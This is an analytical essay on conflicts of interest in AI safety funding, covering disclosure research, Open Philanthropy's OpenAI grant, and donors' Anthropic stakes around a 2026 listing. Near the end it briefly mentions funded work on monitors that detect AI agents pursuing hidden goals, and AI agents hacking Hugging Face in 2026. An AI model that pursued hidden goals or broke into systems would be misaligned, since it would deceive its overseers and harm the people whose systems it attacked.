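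### When disclosure helped

Advisers in those experiments couldn't get rid of their conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when they can. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised someone who could see only a small part of it. When the conflict was unavoidable, disclosure raised the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. When their choice stayed secret, 63% took the conflicted pay, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Disclosure also raised the share of advised people who got the answer right from 14% to 35%.

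Managers can avoid some conflicts, such as board seats, but not others, such as family ties. The 2020 draft also gave them a choice much like the one in the experiment, because they could avoid publication by not voting. If managers behave like these advisers, the main benefit of a publication rule might be more recusals, even if no donor reads the write-ups. That would suit Vollmer's side of the argument better than Habryka's.

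Other studies found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or when listeners could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, whenever a listener chose to start sanctions, the experimenters' system punished advisers who had given bad advice, even if the listener couldn't tell that the advice was bad. Cain has an intellectual stake as an author of the original experiments, but the objection is good and applies strongly to AI safety grants, where the failure of a project that was unlikely to succeed is little evidence of bias. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputations to a coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers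 compete for clients.

### From the laboratory to a grant write-up

People in the laboratory hear the advice before they decide, whereas a donor usually reads a write-up after the fund has approved the grant and can only decide whether to give again. The manager's colleagues are much more like the guessers, because they hear a conflicted person's case before they vote. The coin-jar results are therefore a better argument against relying on internal disclosure, including Coefficient's mildest remedy of telling the approver, than against publication. An investigator who has just declared a friendship may push harder to overcome the scepticism she expects. But she isn't paid to exaggerate and has to keep working with the approver, so the effect could be much smaller.

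Disclosure may also make it awkward for colleagues to say no. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When advisers hid their interest in the worse lottery, 52% of people followed their advice, compared with 81% when advisers disclosed it, although disclosure made people trust the advice less. Many felt uncomfortable about denying the adviser a reward. In a follow-up, 84% complied when the adviser made the disclosure, but 52% did when it came from a third party. Letting people change their minds after the adviser had left reduced compliance from 88% to 50%.

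These results support having a lawyer or a fund's chair, rather than the investigator, tell approvers about a tie. They also support the separate ballot that EA Funds uses for serious conflicts.

A donor reading at home feels little of that pressure, but may take the disclosure as a sign of expertise. Sah describes experiments with a blog post about a flat-hunting website. Readers found the post more persuasive when a note in large bold type said the website had paid the blogger. Fewer than half of them remembered the note, and asking readers to think about the note weakened the effect. A write-up that mentions two years of working with the grantee could easily come across as a recommendation too.

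Studies of people reading research are a closer match to grant write-ups, though their results are inconsistent. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and 1,500 US adults how far they believed various findings, then told them about a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. A $1 million consulting fee reduced trust by 44%, not much more than the 37% for a $10,000 fee. If donors react similarly, a fund may lose nearly as much trust by disclosing a mild friendship as by disclosing a close one. But the respondents knew that the survey was about conflicts, and they were estimating their own reactions.

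Such estimates can be wrong. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts, in which only some reviewers saw the authors' conflict statements. The statements had no effect on any of the quality ratings, although John reports that reviewers thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers lacked clear guidelines on how a conflict should change their evaluation. Donors also lack guidelines on how much to discount a grant to a manager's housemate.

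Donors respond to some published information. Galle and Farwell (2021), in *Does Mandatory Disclosure Matter?*, found that donors penalised US charities with high fundraising costs when disclosure was mandatory or a third party reported the costs. But donors can compare fundraising costs numerically, which they can't do with friendships. *Spreading the News*, a study of charities that had lost money to fraud, found that donations fell more if a charity's disclosure wasn't transparent, but only when the media covered the case.

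A publication rule might work even if most donors ignore the disclosures, as long as a few people read them carefully and tell the rest. In 2017 riceissa did much of this reading and reporting for Open Philanthropy's grants with a single table. The typical donor seems unlikely to correct for a relationship without such help.

### Publishing less than the relationship

A fund could publish its policy without disclosing individual relationships. This would protect people's privacy, and the policy could still be as explicit as Habryka wanted. Donors would know that managers must recuse themselves from decisions about a partner, but would have to trust that they do so.

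A grantmaker could also disclose that a manager had a conflict over a grant without describing it. This protects privacy better in a large field than in a small one, where acquaintances can often guess what the conflict was. It also makes the disclosure harder to use. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, an author's political ties reduced trust by 17% on average, while a company's right to review a study based on its data reduced it by 52%. Readers who see only the word "conflict" can't tell how much to lower their trust, and some will assume the worst. Labels such as "mild" and "moderate or strong" would help if someone other than the conflicted manager chose them.

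One charity reviewer told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. The reviewer had previously held others to demanding standards on conflicts, but had since accumulated many conflicts and couldn't disclose them all individually because of another ethical constraint. A commenter objected that if everything counts as a conflict then nothing does, and proposed labels like those above. The reviewer had tried something similar in an earlier draft, but couldn't even reveal that a conflict with a particular organisation existed.

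The blanket warning was honest, and a cautious reader could respond by ignoring the whole review, but it didn't help readers decide which parts to doubt. A reader who trusts every assessment 28% less still ranks the same organisation first. Leaving out the conflicted organisations would have been worse for confidentiality, since their absence might have revealed which ones they were.

A fund can publish yearly counts of conflicts without pointing to any one grant. It could report, for example, that its managers declared 15 conflicts among 200 applications, stepped aside in 11 cases and voted in four. Unlike write-ups, these figures can cover rejected applicants. A surprisingly low count would give donors a reason to ask whether managers were reporting their ties. But a fund with two grantmakers shouldn't break the figures down by type, because "one romantic relationship" could refer to very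 few people. It could combine figures from several years instead.

A forum user suggested that a grantmaker could answer private questions about whether a particular employee steps aside from decisions about a particular person, without giving the reason. Donors could then check the cases that worry them, but a jealous former partner could ask the same questions, and a "yes" would reveal that some tie exists.

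A commenter on Habryka's draft proposed letting applicants request a particular manager's recusal, either when they apply or after they see the proposed conflict statement but before the final decision. The draft didn't require publishing a recused manager's relationship with an applicant, so the relationship would stay private. To avoid writing statements for hopeless applications, the managers could first reject those by unanimous vote, so one hostile manager couldn't reject an application alone.

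Letting applicants request a committee member's recusal gives them the choice that the draft gave only to managers. It works only if applicants know who is on the committee. Some would use it to remove a sceptic, so a fund might limit each applicant to one request. The fund shouldn't ask for a reason, because the applicant would then have to describe the relationship they wanted to keep private.

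## Family, employment and financial ties to frontier AI companies

In 2017, Open Philanthropy removed most relationship disclosures from its website but kept those about its grant to OpenAI. The OpenAI disclosures name four people, three of whom now work at Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Two of the largest donors to AI safety, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A funder can ask an employee to step aside over a marriage or friendship, but it's harder to know what to do when its donors have the conflict.

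### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, with Karnofsky, its executive director, joining OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to push for research on aligning AI with human intentions, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

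Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not the money. It justified the size of the grant with reasoning similar to that in the hits-based giving essay. It argued that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risks. Its forecast of OpenAI's importance has held up well.

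The disclosures are two sentences near the end of the page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties could have affected the decision in more than one way. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best organisations to get close to, largely on the advice of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It also saw the informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage, because they would help the organisations communicate. They probably did, but a funder that treats closeness as a merit will tend to favour organisations its staff already know.

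It isn't clear whether Karnofsky stepped aside from any part of the decision. The grant page doesn't name the grant investigator or mention a recusal. In 2016 every recommendation needed sign-off from both Karnofsky and Tuna, so he probably approved this one. He could have left the approval to Tuna and still joined the board, but full recusal would have made little sense because his involvement was the main thing Open Philanthropy was paying for. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, announced the board seat on its website, so the donors presumably knew about the dual role.

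Much of the later criticism is about how the grant affected OpenAI. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant who had looked through communications from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. They thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. A critic replied that OpenAI might have run out of money before it was successful enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

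We can't tell from either argument whether the relationships biased the decision. If the defender is right and OpenAI would have found the money anyway, the case for the grant depends even more on what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Open Philanthropy planned to consider this in yearly reviews and a more detailed one after three years, but it doesn't seem to have published the results. Another critic wanted objective third parties to re-evaluate the major decisions that Karnofsky and Christiano had taken part in. The three-year review would have been a good opportunity to bring in a reviewer with no personal ties to either of them.

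Open Philanthropy published a frank disclosure, which critics could then quote, but it covered only the ties that existed at the time. The grant page doesn't mention that Daniela Amodei later worked at OpenAI and acquired equity in it.

### Karnofsky's path to Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group of seven that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, names Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president.

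By early 2023 Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei and was one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023), he announced that from 8 March he would take about three months off, possibly longer, to work directly on AI safety. He wanted to start with standards under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that posed too much risk. The companies would enforce these standards themselves at first, and governments might later.

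Karnofsky's project could directly affect his wife's company. In the comments on his announcement, one person warned that companies can design self-regulation mainly to avoid government regulation, and that conflicts of interest tend to work through bias and self-deception. Another asked how much of the couple's equity was legally pledged to charity. Karnofsky replied that his wife had made a pledge, not legally binding, of 80% of her Anthropic equity and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He planned to be "highly transparent" about the conflict.

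A pledge of 80% still leaves a household with a lot to gain. The seven co-founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the November 2026 listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If their stakes are equal, each co-founder would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion.

In April 2024 Karnofsky announced that he was leaving for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where he would have no authority over grants. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that a clearer separation between himself and Open Philanthropy's grant decisions would be good for the organisation, particularly because of his marriage. This announcement is the closest thing to a published recusal, and it settled his role from then on. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published which decisions he had stayed out of before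 he left.

Adam Scholl, a commenter, thought the conflict was more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether the couple might sell some equity. Karnofsky answered that his wife wasn't planning to sell all of it. He said this was her decision, and that the shares came with important voting rights.

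The voting rights are a reasonable consideration, because a founder who sells shares over safety concerns may transfer influence to someone who cares less about safety. But this argument for keeping shares applies best to people who can change how the company behaves, and it gives them a reason to keep their conflict of interest indefinitely.

Karnofsky also argued in the Carnegie announcement that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the equity. He had said publicly that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development. Advice is more credible when it goes against the adviser's financial interest, but readers would have to keep checking that Karnofsky's advice still did.

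Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* says that Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments for managing the risks of its models. He led the development of the version that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he argued around then for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics consider this motivated reasoning, but he may simply have concluded that companies won't agree to anything more demanding.

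Karnofsky's departure ended his conflict as a grantmaker, but may have created one for his former colleagues. Some of them presumably assess applications from people who evaluate or criticise his current employer. Coefficient asks investigators to list close friends and mentors, and Karnofsky, as its former chief executive, could be either to many senior staff. If Coefficient recused all of them, it might have few experienced people left to assess those grants.

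Another Open Philanthropy employee, Luke Muehlhauser, had a more direct tie to Anthropic. He sat on the company's board, then resigned because the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy. One commentator didn't see why an Anthropic director couldn't also support strong regulation. In principle a director could, but someone who knows a company's confidential plans would find it awkward to fund campaigns for rules that affect those plans.

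### What Moskovitz and Tallinn own

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz, the main donor to AI safety, took part. He then owned part of a company whose value some of the grants might affect. A forum user argued that calling this a conflict of interest was "a big stretch" because Moskovitz's investment hadn't gone through Open Philanthropy. No Open Philanthropy employee had to approve the investment, but Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic regardless of how he invested.

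Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from selling it, according to a *New York Times* article that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars when the company listed. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting board observer at Anthropic. He told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

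The couple gave away billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, which few investors would have done. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that received the shares, so outsiders can't find out who votes them, when the nonprofit might sell them, or what it will do with the money. If it eventually funds Coefficient's grants, a higher Anthropic share price will mean a larger AI safety budget.

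It's less clear how Tallinn manages his stake in Anthropic. SFF's public announcements don't seem to give the size of the stake or set a rule for grants that could affect the company. He was SFF's only funder in 2025, so even recommenders who owned no Anthropic shares were directing money from a shareholder.

### Why replacing the grantmaker doesn't help

Suppose a nonprofit owns $5 billion of Anthropic shares and uses the proceeds to make grants. It receives an application for $1 million from a group campaigning for strict limits on AI development. The campaign has a 1% chance of success, and success would halve the value of the shares.

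The expected loss on the shares is 1% of $2.5 billion, or $25 million. Someone who wanted to maximise the nonprofit's future grants would therefore treat this as a $26 million grant, and would turn it down unless the campaign was extremely good. If the investigator is married to an Anthropic employee, the nonprofit can give the application to a colleague who has no personal bias, but the nonprofit's expected loss is still $25 million.

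A donor's financial ties can affect grantmaking even if nobody gives an order. Staff know where their budget comes from, and they may avoid proposing a grant that they expect the donor to dislike, even one the donor might have been happy to approve. Moskovitz, for example, says he wants Anthropic to slow down, so he might accept a fall in its share price as the result of a successful campaign. But an employee who assumes otherwise could drop the campaign's grant application before Moskovitz hears of it.

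The conflict can also affect decisions made before anyone applies for a grant, such as how much to spend on technical research, policy and public campaigns, and whom to hire to run each programme. If a funder decides not to fund protests at all, investigators will have no protest grants to recuse themselves from.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and ended the first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Before that, investors and staff had few chances to sell their shares. Current and former employees got their first chance in February 2026, when they could sell up to a combined $6 billion. A public market makes it much easier for donors to remove a conflict by selling their shares, once any restrictions on selling have ended.

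The public listing also makes the size of the conflict visible every day. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. At a $1 trillion valuation, a stake worth $5 billion at the first day's close would be worth less than $3 billion. The Next Web argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A serious AI accident might therefore reduce the money available to investigate it just when that money is needed.

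The listing will probably bring many new donors into the field. Besides the co-founders' pledges, Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. It also matches gifts of shares by its roughly 5,300 employees with shares of its own. If the co-founders gave 1% of their pledged money to AI safety, that would be about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to spend on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. Most of the new money hasn't arrived, though, because many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

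Coefficient could end up directing some of the new giving. It invites donations from people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also said in July that he didn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role in the new giving. But if Anthropic's staff became major donors, Coefficient would have a reason to keep them happy, even if Moskovitz had no connection to the company.

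The organisations that check Anthropic's work have the same problem. The February 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review companies' safety claims. Karnofsky pointed out that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* considers what happens if Anthropic's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee the company.

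METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published conflict policy on donations from AI company employees.

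Even a strict policy will face some odd cases. If a junior engineer at Anthropic gives shares to an evaluator and the company matches the gift, half the total comes from the company. The evaluator also becomes a shareholder until it sells the shares. It could refuse the match and accept only cash, but the engineer may have chosen to give shares because of the match or the tax benefits.

### The AI Safety Fund

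AI companies pay directly for some research on their own models. The AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic backers, including Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund chose a group of 11 grantees from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total.

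Apollo Research received funding to build monitors that detect AI agents pursuing hidden goals, and SecureBio received funding to test whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. An AI company might prefer not to publicise findings that its agents pursue hidden goals or can carry out such tasks.

At first the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund, which pays people to study the companies' models. The announcement describes the selection process as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers or mention a rule on conflicts.

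Competition between the companies offers some protection, since Google, for example, has little reason to block research that might embarrass OpenAI. The companies also know which safety problems are urgent, and some of the work may depend on their cooperation. But all four would benefit from research that makes their products safer to sell and not from research that strengthens the case for a moratorium.

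None of the 11 projects appears to be about the companies' conduct or whether they should stop. The fund had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, so someone who wanted to study whether the companies keep their safety promises probably wouldn't have applied. The lack of such projects therefore isn't evidence that reviewers rejected them. Recusing a reviewer who used to work at Anthropic wouldn't change the topics the fund asked for.

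### Selling, giving away and separating

Selling the shares is the most complete financial remedy. A donor who exchanges Anthropic shares for a broad index fund no longer gains much when Anthropic does well, because any Anthropic shares in the fund would be a small part of it. The donor also loses any voting rights and any later growth that could have paid for grants. Neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn seems to have announced a full sale.

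A funder could also set up a separate committee for grants that affect companies its donors own. For this to work, the donor would have to hand over the money in advance, in cash, and give up the power to change the committee's decisions. Suppose a donor gives $50 million to a committee whose members own no AI shares and serve fixed terms. A fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't reduce that budget, and until the $50 million ran out, the donor couldn't punish the committee by withholding money. But members chosen by the donor might still share the donor's views.

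| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the shares | Future profit from the company | Friendships and shared views | No announced full sale by Moskovitz or Tallinn |
| Moving shares to a charity | The donor's personal profit | The charity's dependence on the share price | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Restricted trading list | Staff trading in listed companies | The donors' holdings | Coefficient |
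| Leaving a role | One person's divided loyalty | The funder's other ties | Muehlhauser, and Karnofsky in 2024 |
| Separate grant committee | The donor's control over sensitive grants | The choice of members | Meridian came closest, at the AI Safety Fund |
| Refusing donations | The recipient's dependence on the company | Friendships and shared views | METR |

Coefficient Giving's trading list applies to team members, but not to Moskovitz and Tuna as donors. A public statement of what the donors hold, directly or through charities they control, would be easy to add. Coefficient could also name the person who decides on grants that might reduce the value of those holdings. Neither step would reveal anything about a friendship or a marriage, so the privacy argument for keeping disclosures internal is much weaker here.

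### Whether a stake can pay for criticism

A good argument for keeping the shares is that a safety-minded shareholder can spend the gains on critics of the company. If everyone who worries about AI sold, the shares would go to less worried buyers, who would spend the profits on luxuries or more data centres. If the nonprofit with $5 billion of shares spent a tenth of their value each year and gave 1% of that spending to critics, the critics would get $5 million a year, which is a lot for a small campaign group.

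SFF provides some of the best evidence that a funder with a financial interest in an AI company can still support the industry's strongest opponents. In 2025, it recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI in a round paid for entirely by Tallinn, who has an interest in Anthropic. MIRI argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, which would presumably be terrible for Anthropic's share price. Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that MIRI would get little of the money from sales of Anthropic stock. Tallinn may have used money from other investments, but he had the power to reduce the grant.

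Coefficient has also funded criticism, including of itself. It is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article on Anthropic's donors. The article reported an accusation by Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, that Coefficient doesn't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder that controlled its grantees' coverage would probably have kept the accusation out. But reporting it threatens Anthropic much less than funding PauseAI US would.

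The $36 million that Coefficient gave Redwood Research in November 2025 is weaker evidence. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. This was useful scrutiny of a frontier AI company, but OpenAI invited it and is Anthropic's rival, so even a funder that wanted Anthropic to do well could have been happy to pay for it.

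Elmore's accusation is difficult to test because Coefficient doesn't publish its reasons for rejecting applications. It might have turned PauseAI US down to protect Anthropic, because it thinks protests don't work, or because its staff agree with Anthropic that careful companies should stay at the frontier. The last explanation would worry critics even if nobody involved owned any Anthropic shares, and selling the stake wouldn't address it.

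This disagreement now extends well beyond protest groups. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Some of those researchers will need grants. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds a large share of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, but much of the new money will come from people who chose to work at Anthropic.
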